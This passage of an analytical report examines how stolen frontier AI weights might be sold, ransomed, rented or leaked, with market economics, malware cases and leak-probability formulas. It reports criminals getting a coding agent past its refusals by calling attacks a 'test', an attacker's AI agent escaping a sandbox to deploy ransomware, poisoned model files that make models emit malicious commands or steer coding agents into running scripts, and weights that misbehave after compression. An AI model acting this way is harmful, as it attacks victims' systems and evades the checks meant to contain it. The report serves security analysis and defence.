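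Advertisements are therefore a poor measure of sales. CNews' *RED Security* (2026) reports that forum adverts for AI attack and fraud tools rose about fivefold in a year, but many of the products may have had few customers. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* found that most of the more advanced tools that promise to automate a whole attack are based on free, open-source programs for testing security.

Many imitations have used the name of WormGPT, the criminal chatbot whose customer data leaked. The original appeared in June 2023 and ran on GPT-J, a free model with only six billion weights. It cost €60–100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private installation, and closed that August after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its maker. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks later bought access to two new versions and questioned both until they output their hidden instructions (*Cato CTRL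 Threat Research*, 2025). One ran on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

The evidence is stronger for Mixtral, because the hidden instructions named it and the chatbot's answers included technical details that match its design. The Grok finding seems to rest mainly on the chatbot's answers about what model it was, and such answers are often wrong. If the finding is right, customers who thought they were using the seller's own model were sending their questions to xAI. A seller could fake a demonstration of stolen weights the same way, by forwarding the buyer's questions to the developer's service.

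A dishonest seller could also deliver a working model that wasn't the one advertised. An open-weight model trained on Claude's answers would write much like Claude, and the buyer might notice the difference only on hard tasks. As the gap between open-weight and closed models narrows, such fakes become harder to detect but do less harm, since a buyer who can't tell a free model from a stolen one has lost little besides the money. Someone paying $1 million would test the model much more thoroughly than someone paying $60.

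### Reputation, escrow and private circles

Some criminal markets control cheating fairly well. *Then and Now*, by Allodi, Corradin and Massacci, compares a forum that failed to do this with one that managed it. The first was Carders.de, a German market for stolen card numbers whose database leaked in 2010. Its reputation scores were useless, and members tried to trade with known cheats as often as with anyone else. The second was a Russian-language market for exploits and other attack tools, which the researchers had infiltrated.

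On the Russian forum, only members with more than 30 posts could rate others, which made it harder to build a reputation with fake accounts. Anyone who felt cheated could bring a case before the administrators. The accused had seven days to reply, both sides submitted chat logs and payment records, and other members gave evidence. The administrators took 29 days to settle a $2,800 dispute and banned the seller. In a $1,400 dispute, they cleared a seller who showed that his internet connection had failed when the payment arrived.

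Reputation works less well for a sale of weights. A ban is a serious punishment for someone who makes many small sales, but a seller could earn more by cheating one buyer out of $1 million than from years of honest trade. In March 2024 the well-known ransomware gang BlackCat shut down after a partner accused it of keeping all of a $22 million ransom. An employee who steals a model has no reputation to lose and may never sell anything else.

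Many forums also offer escrow, in which a trusted member, often an administrator, holds the buyer's money until the buyer has checked the goods. A stolen password can be checked in a minute, but checking a frontier model means copying about two terabytes onto suitable machines and testing it for hours. A dishonest buyer could then falsely claim that the file was faulty, demand the money back and keep a copy. To settle the dispute, the escrow holder would need suitable machines, technical skill and the file itself. Escrow would therefore make a fair deal more likely, but it would also give another criminal a chance to keep the weights.

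A private deal through people who have worked together before seems more promising. An exploit broker could test the weights and pay for them in instalments, as it does with exploits. Each side would risk losing future deals if it cheated. But the broker would also have a copy of the weights, and few people who steal AI models are likely to have such contacts.

### Malware, police and hidden marks

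Criminals have long hidden malware in goods they sell to each other. Herley and Florêncio mention phishing kits, ready-made tools for stealing passwords, that secretly sent everything they collected to the kits' creators. Model files can also hide malware. Düzgün reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) that on 26 November 2026 the security project Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. The uploaders had advertised all five as uncensored, so the most likely victims were people who wanted a model without safeguards.

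Two of the five files had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. Days later, the uploader changed the template, a small program in the file that prepares each question for the model. The model then began every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the program could steal browser passwords, record the webcam and target cryptocurrency wallets, and that antivirus software raised no alert. The other three models were designed to make coding agents download and run a script. Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but that a copy of one was still available on Ollama's site.

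Five in 3.27 million is a tiny share on a public site, where anyone can inspect the files, but the share could be higher in private sales, where a seller can prepare a trap for one rich customer. Düzgün says another common format, Safetensors, doesn't allow this trick because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end. Safetensors wouldn't protect a buyer who also had to run the thief's own loading software, which a closed model with an unfamiliar design might need.

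In May, attackers used loading software in this way when they published a fake copy of a model that OpenAI had released. Its loading program installed password-stealing malware, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). The Hacker News reports that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads, many of which the attackers had probably faked.

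The weights can also contain hidden unwanted behaviour. Researchers have built models that seem harmless at full precision but misbehave after ordinary compression, and a buyer short of memory would compress the model. Running the model on an isolated machine would prevent most data theft, but a buyer who wants it to break into networks has to connect it to one.

Police can pose as buyers or sellers. From 2006 to 2008, an FBI agent helped run DarkMarket, a forum for card fraud, and police arrested more than 50 of its members. In the Coca-Cola case, the thieves thought they were dealing with Pepsi, but their contact was an undercover agent. A buyer of weights has to worry from the first message that the seller is an agent too, since an offer of a famous stolen model would make good bait.

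Police or the developer could also flood the market with fakes, an idea Herley and Florêncio discuss for card numbers. If a number costs the thief $1 to obtain and earns the buyer $1.50, adding one worthless number for every good one cuts the expected value to 75 cents. That is less than the thief's cost, so the trade stops. A thief who already has the weights has no further costs and could still sell at a lower price. But a few dozen false offers after a theft would cost very little and make the real one harder to find. The developer would also have to avoid confirming the theft in public, as GitHub did, because buyers would then know that at least one offer may be real.

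A developer can also hide marks in its model. Besides using the secret passphrase that Banerjee suggested, it can vary the weights slightly between copies, so that a recovered file shows which copy leaked. That kind of mark mainly endangers the seller, especially an employee with access to only one copy. Compression or retraining might weaken a mark, but a buyer who doesn't know what the mark is can't check whether it is gone.

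### The promise to sell only once

Even if the file is genuine and clean, the seller can keep a copy and sell it again. The GitHub thieves promised to destroy their copy after one sale, but no buyer could have checked, because even a video of the deletion wouldn't show how many other copies existed. Herley and Florêncio describe a similar problem with bank passwords, which sellers can also sell repeatedly. A buyer of weights can't do anything to other people's copies, whereas a buyer of a password can at least change it and shut the others out, although the bank will probably alert the customer.

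Paying in instalments discourages exploit sellers from reselling, but it would protect a buyer of weights less. Instalments could discourage the seller from publishing the weights, but a second private sale may leave no sign, so the first buyer wouldn't know to stop paying.

For a buyer who wants an advantage over others, the most it makes sense to offer is:

offer = chance the file is real × (chance of no resale × value if exclusive + chance of resale × value if shared)

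Suppose a state values the weights at $10 million if nobody else gets them and $2 million if others do, and thinks there is a 50% chance they are real. If it fully believed the seller's promise of exclusivity, it could offer up to $5 million. If it thought there was a 75% chance of resale, it could offer at most $2 million. The lower offer would give the seller more reason to look for a second customer. A buyer who expects this should assume the seller will resell, and offer no more than $1 million.

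The risk that the thief will resell the weights lowers offers most from states and AI companies that want a lead over their rivals, and these buyers also have the most money. A government could reduce the risk by giving the thief a job and a home within reach of its police. A thief selling on a forum can't give a private buyer any comparable assurance.

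## Would selling pay a thief better than ransom, renting or private use?

A buyer who doubts that the file is real and expects the thief to resell it will offer far less than the weights are worth. The thief may therefore make more money by demanding a ransom from the developer to keep the model off the market, charging criminals a monthly fee to use it, or using it for other crimes. Some thieves would give the weights away.

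### What a developer would pay for secrecy

A frontier developer probably values secrecy far more than any criminal values the model, because it could lose customers, its lead over rivals and the trust of governments if the weights leaked. A thief demanding a ransom also needs no hardware to run the model, already knows whom to ask and should get an answer within weeks.

Li and Liao (2021), in *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware*, worked out how much a victim should be willing to pay a gang that has both locked and copied its files:

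maximum ransom = chance of getting the files back × value of the files + chance that the thief keeps the data secret × loss if the data gets out

A developer whose weights have only been copied still has the file, so it has no reason to pay to get it back. If a leak would cost the developer $500 million, but it thinks paying has only a 2% chance of keeping the copy secret, it should pay no more than $10 million.

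That chance may well be low. A thief who expects to steal only once gains by selling the data whether or not the victim pays, if someone will buy it. In Li and Liao's model, the victim foresees this and pays nothing. A gang that plans to extort more victims has a reason to keep its promises. It also has a reason to carry out its threats, as FulcrumSec did when Novo Nordisk refused to pay.

A thief whom the developer trusted to delete the weights would earn more by ransoming them than by selling them, because the developer's loss from their release could easily be a hundred times what a criminal buyer would pay. Li and Liao found that gangs always earned more by selling data as well as demanding ransoms than by only threatening to publish it, but in their simulation, outsiders paid as much for the data as the victim lost from its release.

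However, victims have little reason to trust extortionists. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Klue told its customers that Icarus was deleting the data, but a second group then listed 195 companies it said were affected and demanded money from them, according to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*. Icarus asked Klue to tell its customers not to pay the second group. Whether Klue paid Icarus is unconfirmed. Krebs on Security (2026) describes another gang, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLSH), that doesn't seem to want a reputation for keeping its word.

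Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that 15% of its clients, a record low, paid in the second quarter of 2026 when criminals stole data without locking anything. The median ransom across all its cases was $150,000, but the average was $1.88 million, mainly because a gang called Silent Ransom got large sums from law firms by threatening to publish their clients' records.

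A developer might pay as readily as those law firms did, but weights don't normally expose customers' secrets in the same way, and the model will be out of date within a year. Large companies have also become more sceptical of such deals. Coveware says in Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* that paying to stop stolen data from spreading has "de minimis to zero utility". An American developer could face penalties for paying a group under US sanctions.

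### Ransoming a model by destroying it

In July 2026, an attacker tried to make money from AI models without stealing them. Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer and says an AI agent carries out its attacks largely by itself. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes how JadePuffer broke into a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and brought in ENCFORGE, ransomware designed to target AI companies. ENCFORGE encrypts about 180 types of file, including the common formats for weights and training data. The agent first had to get out of the closed-off environment in which Langflow was running. It wrote six scripts, each fixing a fault in the one before, and had a working method in less than five and a half minutes.

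The ransom note gave victims seven days to make contact before the attacker would delete the decryption key. ENCFORGE can't copy files to the attacker, and Sysdig found no leak site. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the threat as destruction rather than disclosure. The attacker needs no buyer and doesn't have to move terabytes out of the network.

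Clark estimates that a company would spend $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild one of its adapted models, and more if it had also lost the training data. This cost roughly limits the ransom. Li and Liao cite evidence that about 60% of victims who paid in 2019 recovered their files. At that rate, a company facing a $500,000 rebuild should pay at most $300,000. JadePuffer did not store the key in its previous campaign, so paying would have been useless. The new program keeps a locked copy of the key that the attacker can open, so JadePuffer could now honour a deal.

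The method would work badly against a frontier developer. Clark says backups may be weeks or months behind, but this matters mainly for models that are still changing. The weights of a finished model don't change, so one copy out of the attacker's reach is enough to restore it. A developer that serves millions of customers has copies on many machines, and a thief who can read one of them would find it much harder to destroy them all. JadePuffer is a greater danger to small companies that keep their only adapted model next to its training data.

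### Renting out the stolen model

A thief who rents out the model keeps the only stolen copy and can still sell it later. Renters also risk much less than someone who buys the file, because they can try the service for a month and cancel if it disappoints them.

A thief who ran a public paid service would probably lose money, because they would lack the chips and scale to match the developer's prices. Banerjee makes this argument about Russia. He makes an exception for a model that the developer hasn't released and that offers better value than anything on sale, but he expects the developer to respond by releasing its own best model, which it could run more cheaply than the thief could.

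His argument is convincing for customers who can choose between the two services. It is weaker for people whom the developer has banned or won't serve, since the developer's low prices don't help them. The thief would still have to compete for these customers with resellers of stolen accounts, who pay nothing for computing, and with free models with their safeguards removed. Many criminals also get past a mainstream product's refusals. IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) reports that the operators of the Aurora ransomware used Cursor's AI coding agent to attack seven companies.

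At Jet Night's price of $60 a month, a service would need 500 to 1,050 subscribers to cover the $30,000 to $63,000 monthly rent of one eight-chip machine. Poison Claude had nearly 900 active users, and a thief with that many subscribers might roughly break even before paying anyone to run the service. At $100 a month, 1,000 subscribers would leave $37,000 to $70,000 a month after rent. That is a decent criminal income, but it would take years to match one sale for a few million dollars, and the model would not stay competitive for that long.

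The result changes for a restricted model like Mythos in April, which had no free equivalent for about five months. The developer could release the model with safeguards, as Banerjee's argument suggests, but that would not satisfy customers who want it without them. If 100 hackers each paid $5,000 a month, the thief would take in $2.5 million over the five months and spend about $630,000 on two machines. The number of customers and the price are guesses, and the developer could also subscribe and recognise its model.

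### Private use, cheap copies and free release

A thief who uses the model for crime gains only the extra money it makes compared with a free model or a stolen account. For phishing or fraud, this is probably close to nothing. The most promising use is to search for zero-day flaws and sell the exploits. Exploits already have buyers, and a broker can't tell whether a stolen model found the flaw, so the thief could make money from the weights without offering them to anyone. This takes skill, and it pays well only if the model finds flaws that other people's models miss.

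Selling many copies cheaply would bring in money sooner than waiting for one rich buyer, but each sale adds to the risk of getting caught. If each buyer has a 1% chance of being an undercover officer, a thief who sells to 20 people has an 18% chance of selling to at least one. The price would also drop as soon as the first buyers began to resell.

Giving the weights away earns nothing directly, though the thief might make some money from the publicity, as the *Grand Theft Auto VI* leaker did with a memecoin. A giveaway takes little time and leaves no payment for police to trace. Banerjee thinks activists who believe in open models might do it, which fits how LLaMA and Miqu leaked.

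### The attention a frontier theft would draw

Police give most data thefts low priority, but the theft of a frontier model would also concern intelligence services. The attack on Colonial Pipeline shows how much trouble that kind of attention can bring. In May 2021 the ransomware gang DarkSide caused a six-day shutdown of the pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Within days the gang announced that it was closing, saying that its servers had been seized and that someone had emptied the account from which it paid its partners, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads* notes that DarkSide may instead have taken its partners' money. The US Justice Department later recovered about $2.3 million of the roughly $4.4 million ransom.

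Other criminals also distanced themselves from DarkSide. The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads* (2021) reported that XSS, a leading Russian-language forum, had banned advertisements for ransomware partnerships and the sale or rental of ransomware. Another such forum, Exploit, did the same a day later. The Record listed RaidForums as a third forum with a ban, but ReliaQuest's *How has forum life adapted to the recent ransomware ban* found that the RaidForums administrator had been joking.

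The bans formally remained in place, but the ransomware trade continued. After the FBI seized the ransomware forum RAMP in January 2026, some criminals urged XSS to allow ransomware again, and its administrators refused, according to Rapid7's *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026). In 2021, however, ReliaQuest saw no drop in listings of access to company networks, which ransomware gangs need. XSS and Exploit removed most ransomware advertisements and banned several gangs' representatives, but one gang was allowed to keep a post seeking "pentesters & access brokers". RAMP opened about two months after the bans. By early 2026, two other forums, T1erOne and Rehub, were openly accepting ransomware advertisements. T1erOne charges $450 to join or asks for a record of activity elsewhere, while almost anyone can join Rehub.

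*XSS.is, The Forum That Ran the Ransomware Supply Chain Is Down* (Paganini, 2026) quotes an analysis of XSS's leaked database that calls the forum's ban "reputation management, not a change of business". The ban didn't protect the forum from police. French investigators opened a case in July 2021, and four years later police in Kyiv arrested the alleged administrator, whom Europol accuses of earning more than €7 million as a middleman in criminal deals.

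Forums would probably not refuse stolen weights automatically. The 2021 bans covered ransomware, and in 2026 forums carried offers of Mistral's and GitHub's code. An administrator who saw a frontier model making headlines might well delete the post to avoid becoming the next target. By then, interested buyers could already have contacted the seller, and another forum would probably take the listing. The seller would mainly lose access to a trusted forum's escrow service and large audience.

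A sale of stolen weights may never appear on a public forum. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*, reports that public listings of network access fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to about 370 a year later. ZeroFox, which counted the listings, thinks brokers very likely moved to private channels after police seized several forums. If sellers of weights do the same, the lack of a public listing is weaker evidence than it once was that nobody is selling.

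### An example with numbers

Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, compares a ransomware gang to someone playing a lottery, whose expected profit depends on the size of the payment, the chance of getting it and the cost of the attack. The same approach works for a thief who already has the weights, with the risk of arrest added:

expected gain = chance of success × income − costs − added chance of arrest × loss from arrest

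This example assumes a gang has stolen a model the public can already use, and regards an arrest as a loss of $3 million. The 15% chance of being paid a ransom is Coveware's payment rate, the computing costs come from the rental prices above, and the other numbers are guesses.

| Option | Time | Income if it works | Chance of success | Expected costs | Added chance of arrest | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
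| Ransom from the developer | 1–2 months | $10 million | 15% | $50,000 | 20% | $850,000 |
| One private sale | 1–3 months | $3 million | 25% | $50,000 | 10% | $400,000 |
| The gang's own crimes | 3 months | $1 million more than with other tools | 30% | $190,000 | 5% | −$40,000 |
| Free release | Days | Nothing | – | Almost nothing | 5% | −$150,000 |
| Twenty sales at $20,000 | 1–3 months | $400,000 | 50% | $50,000 | 20% | −$450,000 |
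| Renting to 1,000 people at $100 a month | 1 year | $1.2 million | 30% | $360,000 | 20% | −$600,000 |

The expected cost of renting assumes that the gang gives up after three months if too few customers come. On these numbers, deleting the file would be better than any of the last four options, because the gang would gain nothing and lose nothing. But if the gang felt safe from arrest, it would value twenty cheap sales at $150,000 and expect to break even on renting.

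Ransom ranks first only because the assumed payment is so large. A private sale would earn as much if the developer would pay only $7 million, or if the chance of payment were about 10% instead of 15%. At Coveware's average payment of $1.88 million, the gang would expect to lose about $370,000 by demanding a ransom. The estimate for a private sale is just as uncertain. It assumes a 25% chance of finding a buyer, which is generous because no sale of frontier weights is known, and the gang would expect to lose money if the chance were below about 12%.

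The comparison depends most on how much a private buyer would pay. For a restricted model with a long lead in hacking, a state might offer $20 million, which would raise the expected gain from a sale to $4.65 million. A ransom would have to reach about $35 million to match that at the same 15% chance.

An employee who stole the weights would also have more reason to sell them. A ransom demand would prompt the developer to investigate the few people who had access, while a quiet sale might not. If the chance of arrest were 60% for a ransom and 15% for a sale, the employee would on average lose $350,000 by demanding a ransom and gain $250,000 by selling.

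A thief could also secretly sell a copy and then demand a ransom. On the gang's original numbers, doing both would be worth $1.25 million. But the developer would be paying to keep the weights secret when a buyer already had them, so the more it suspects a sale, the less it should pay.

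## If weights were sold once, how many people would end up holding them?

A thief who sells one copy of the weights still has the original, so two people hold the file and either can sell it again. If a broker tested the model first, three people hold it. A buyer who resells loses almost nothing except the advantage of being one of the few who have the model.

### How Carberp went from $50,000 to free

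Criminals have lost control of valuable files this way before. Carberp was a malicious program for stealing from online bank accounts. In early 2013 it cost around $40,000 to buy or up to $10,000 a month to rent, according to Finextra's *Carberp banking malware source code leaked*. Then its source code, which would let a buyer make and sell new versions, went on sale. MalwareTech's *Carberp source code, days away from full leak* (2013) puts the first price at around $50,000. As more people got the code, they raced to sell it before somebody leaked it, and some soon asked as little as $2,000.

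SecurityWeek reported that one seller of the Carberp code promised to sell only to a "trustworthy member" of the forum and that another promised to check every customer. Krebs on Security (2013) found an offer dated 5 June to sell the code to a single buyer, starting at $25,000. By mid-June, links to the whole archive were appearing on several forums. It is unclear who started the resale. A researcher at the security firm Trusteer suggested that a cheated buyer had taken revenge, while MalwareTech had heard that a member of the Carberp team sold the code against the others' wishes.

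More people had the Carberp source code than most observers realised. MalwareTech's *Carberp source code now leaked* (2013) recounts how its author got a full copy for free while it was still widely believed that only people who could pay $50,000 had one. Somebody then posted the archive on a Russian-language forum without its password. The password was later posted on the same forum, where only members with 150 posts could see it, and a slightly wrong version soon appeared on another forum.

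The source code of ZeuS, another banking program, took longer to leak. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that a forum member with a spotless record offered it for sale in February 2011, and it had leaked by May, according to BetaNews' *Source code for Carberp security threat leaks into the wild* (2013). Nobody has shown that the sale led to the leak. Both cases are also well known because the code became public, whereas a file whose only buyer kept it secret would leave no trace. They show that a sale can lead to uncontrolled copying within weeks, but not how often it does.

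### Why the price collapses after one sale

The economics paper *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022) explains why the price falls. In its simplest example, one seller has information that two buyers want. Suppose it is worth $1 million to each buyer. People meet in pairs at random times, and any two who make a deal split the gain equally. If the buyers couldn't resell, the seller would get $500,000 from each, or $1 million in total.

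Now suppose that the buyers can resell and that one of them already has the information. The other can get it from either of two people. A seller who holds out for a high price may lose the customer to the other seller, while the buyer loses only a little time by waiting. The formula that Ali and colleagues give for the price at this stage simplifies to:

price = value ÷ (2 + m)

Here m is how often each pair meets, divided by how fast delay reduces the value. The price falls toward zero as people find each other more easily. If a stolen model loses half its value every four months and each pair meets about once a month, m is about 5.8 and the price is $129,000. The price is $37,000 if they meet once a week and under $6,000 if they meet daily.

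Both buyers can foresee this, so each would rather buy second, and neither will pay much to go first. The seller can solve this by choosing one buyer and refusing to deal with the other until the chosen one has paid. The chosen buyer then gains nothing by waiting and pays $500,000.

The seller has no reason to break this rule by selling to the other buyer first. If the seller waits, the seller can expect $500,000 from the chosen buyer, and the other buyer can expect a nearly free copy worth $1 million, for a combined $1.5 million. If the two traded immediately, they would have only $1 million to share, because the price would collapse before the chosen buyer had paid.

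Ali and colleagues prove that the seller earns a substantial sum from at most one buyer, however many there are. With ten buyers, the seller would get $500,000, compared with $5 million if resale were banned. The proof covers every outcome in which people's behaviour depends only on who has the information at the time, but not arrangements that depend on who has already paid, one of which gives the seller the full $5 million.

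In this arrangement, nine of the ten buyers each pay $500,000 before the seller releases anything. The seller then sells the information to the tenth for another $500,000. Now that both the seller and the tenth buyer have it, the price collapses and the other nine get their copies almost for free. This collapse normally ruins the seller, but here it makes paying in advance worthwhile. The nine are willing to do so because there are only nine places, and whoever misses out has to pay the full price anyway.

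### How well the theory fits criminals

The model's central assumption fits a criminal market well, because no court will enforce a promise not to resell, but other assumptions fit badly. For example, the model assumes that everybody knows who already has the information. A thief selling in secret could let each of several buyers believe they were the first, and charge them all a good price until two of them talked to each other or one started reselling.

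The model also leaves out the risk of arrest. A legitimate seller with no other costs will accept almost any price, but a criminal may decide that $5,000 isn't worth the danger. Low prices may therefore stop resale in a criminal market before everyone gets the information cheaply, the outcome the model predicts.

The buyers in the model also don't care who else has the information. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and cite Muto's *An Information Good Market with Symmetric Externalities* (1986), which studied how far information spreads when each new holder affects the others. Buyers who lose by sharing the information may not resell it at all.

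Paying in advance would be hard to arrange. Ali and colleagues suggest payments could go through a public blockchain, where each buyer could see how many others had paid. But this wouldn't prove that the thief had the file or would deliver it. In the example with ten buyers, a thief who had collected nine payments would have $4.5 million and would lose only the last $500,000 by disappearing.

In 2016, the Shadow Brokers tried to auction the National Security Agency's hacking tools, asking bidders to pay in advance and forfeit their bitcoins if they lost, according to WGBH's *Shadow Brokers Claim to Have Hacked the NSA's Hackers* (2016). When that failed, the group promised to publish the password to the files once it had received a total of 10,000 bitcoins (about $6.4 million), SecurityWeek reported. People who paid nothing would have got the password too, so hardly anyone had a reason to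 contribute. By contrast, in the scheme that Ali and colleagues describe, a buyer who refuses to pay early may have to pay later.

The Shadow Brokers gave up for lack of bidders, according to iTnews' *The Shadow Brokers call it quits, release free Windows hacks*. In April 2017 the group published the password to its encrypted files anyway, according to Schneier on Security's *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools* (2017).

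### How fast the number of holders could grow

If each holder passes the file to the same average number of new people in every round of sales, the total grows like compound interest:

holders after t rounds = N(1 + r)^t

N is the number of holders at the start, and r is the average number of new holders that each existing holder adds per round. In the table, N is 2 (the thief and one buyer) and a round is three months.

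| New holders per existing holder each quarter | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 51 |
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 at first, halving every quarter | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The formula is reliable only for the first few rounds, because each sale leaves one fewer potential buyer, and hundreds of people are unlikely to want a frontier model's weights enough to buy them from a criminal. The last row, where the rate of resale halves every quarter, is probably more realistic for a model that is going out of date. The total then levels off just below ten, however long the trade continues. But Carberp's code changed hands within days, and rounds that short would leave time for many more sales before the model aged.

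### The chance that somebody lets the file out

Sales add holders a few at a time, but a free release gives the weights to anybody who wants them. If each of N holders has the same chance p of letting the file out in a year, whether on purpose or because someone hacks them, the chance of at least one leak is:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of N holders independently has a chance p of leaking the weights within a year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. With p at 5%, the chance of a leak is 5% with one holder, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty.

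The 5% is a guess. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar calculation to estimate how long large groups could keep a secret. It found that a conspiracy of a few thousand people would fail within decades. If each member had a 5% chance of talking every year, it would fail within days. But members of a conspiracy usually want it to stay secret, while some holders of stolen weights would be criminals with a copy to sell, so a much higher rate than the paper's is reasonable for them. The chance for an intelligence service might be well below 5%.

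The number of holders may also grow during the year. If it starts at two and doubles every quarter, the chance of a leak is about 32% in the first year and more than 99% in the second.

The formula assumes that each holder's chance of leaking is independent of the others'. It might not be, for instance if they all bought from the same broker and a hacker could use the broker's records to take the file from any of them. Suppose that, depending on how careful the broker was, either every holder has a 1% chance of leaking or every holder has a 9% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. The average is still 5%, but with many holders the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives, because leaks would tend to happen together.

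| Holders | Independent chances | Chances that depend on a shared broker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 35% |
| 50 | 92% | 69% |

Holders can also make each other more likely to leak the weights. Someone who thinks only two copies exist has a valuable secret, but someone who sees ten people selling the same file has little reason to protect it. If this raised each holder's yearly chance of leaking from 5% to 20%, the chance of a leak among ten holders in a year would rise from 40% to 89%. Something like this seems to have happened with Carberp, whose sellers rushed their sales because they expected a leak, which made one more likely.

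### What would slow resale down

Buyers who want an advantage over others are the least likely to resell. Banerjee describes another reason states might keep quiet. If a developer discovers a theft, it will probably tighten its security, so a state that also hopes to steal the next model might get only one chance. He isn't convinced by this argument, since security is hard and attackers may get many chances.

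A state that doesn't resell the weights can still lose control of them. The National Security Agency's hacking tools ended up with the Shadow Brokers, and the iPhone exploits in the Coruna kit passed from a surveillance company's customer to thieves by an unknown route. A sale to a state would therefore probably add only one holder at first, but others could get the weights later.

The size of the file would slow casual copying. Carberp's archive was two gigabytes, and the leading open-weight models are about 780 times as large. But a thief could distribute an encrypted copy over several weeks and release the password later, as happened with Carberp's archive and the Shadow Brokers' files. Anyone who had already downloaded the copy could open it as soon as they received the password.

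The cost of running the model reduces the number of buyers more than the number of sellers. A reseller can keep the weights on a portable drive without renting an accelerator, except perhaps for a few hours to show a buyer that the model works. Most people who couldn't afford to run the model regularly would have no reason to pay for a copy, although some might take a free one in the hope that hardware gets cheaper.

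The most dependable limit on the harm from a leak is that the model goes out of date, since a leak matters much less once a free model is just as good. Raschka found that several major open-weight models were two to six months behind the best closed ones when they came out, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. If there are ten holders and each has a 5% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak in the first four months is only 16%. For hacking, where Barry puts the gap at six to seven months, the chance of a leak in the first seven months is 26%.

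### Would a model that ages quickly sell faster, or not at all?

A holder who wants to sell has to do so quickly, because the price drops every month. But buyers know a free model will soon catch up, so they offer less from the start.

The previous section's estimates for one private sale help show which effect is stronger. The sale would cost a gang $50,000 and carry a 10% risk of arrest, which would mean a $3 million loss, so the gang would want at least $350,000 for a copy. If the copy would fetch $1 million today and loses half its value every four months, the gang has about six months to sell it. But if someone else is already selling the same file and the price has dropped to $129,000, the copy isn't worth selling even today.

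A cautious gang would therefore sell early or not at all. People who feel safe from arrest would keep selling at lower and lower prices, as Carberp's sellers did. The first sale would probably happen sooner because the model is ageing, but many of the resales that would have spread it further would never happen.

As a model ages, a holder becomes more likely to release its weights for free, because they have less to lose by publishing them. Miqu was already an old model when it leaked. Once a model is that old, a leak would mostly interest hobbyists and researchers, who would have a new model to study but few new abilities.

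### Many users of one copy

A stolen model could have thousands of users and only one or two holders. Someone who rents out access keeps the weights on their own machines and sends customers only answers, so gaining customers doesn't add holders. The thousands of people who registered with a supposed hacking AI described by Kommersant didn't need copies of the model it ran on.

This difference matters most when someone tries to stop the misuse. If police seize a rental service's machines or persuade its hosting company to disconnect them, every customer loses access at once. If each customer had a copy of the weights, police would have to find every copy, including any hidden backups.

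However, closing a service doesn't take the weights away from its operator. An operator who escapes arrest can start again from a copy on a portable drive, and one who expects to be caught may sell or publish the weights. Operators are also more likely than private holders to lose the weights to a hacker, because their servers have to accept requests from strangers.

### The first days after a theft

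At first, the developer might not know whether anyone has the weights. Fireworks AI took about a month to report that intruders had reached incomplete models, whereas Carberp's source code went from an exclusive offer to free download links in roughly ten days. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal for AI incidents in general, recommends securing the logs, recording which model versions are involved, restricting access and separating investigators' observations from their interpretations. After a theft of weights, the logs could show whether the whole file left the network and which employee or server had access to the leaked copy.

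If the thief hasn't sold the weights yet, finding that one person could contain the theft. Undercover officers could pose as buyers, and the developer could gain time by offering to negotiate a ransom. Both would need to act quickly, because after the first sale police would have two people to find instead of one.

If a state bought the weights or had them stolen to order, police could do little beyond tracing the seller. The developer could still reduce the value of the stolen copy. For a model good at hacking, this would mean giving more defenders access to the model so they could find and fix software flaws before the state exploited them.

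A public rental service would give police more leads. The developer could subscribe, test whether the model is its own, and trace the servers or the payments. Police would do best to copy the operator's records before shutting the service down, since the records might reveal who supplied the weights and who else has them.

Once several people are selling copies of the weights, the developer and police can't realistically recover every copy. Police could still arrest sellers, and the developer could ask websites to remove links, but warning likely targets of attacks and fixing software flaws would probably prevent more harm. A falling price would be an early sign that the weights are about to spread this far. If an exclusive offer at $1 million became several offers at $50,000 within a few weeks, the developer should prepare for someone to release the weights for free.
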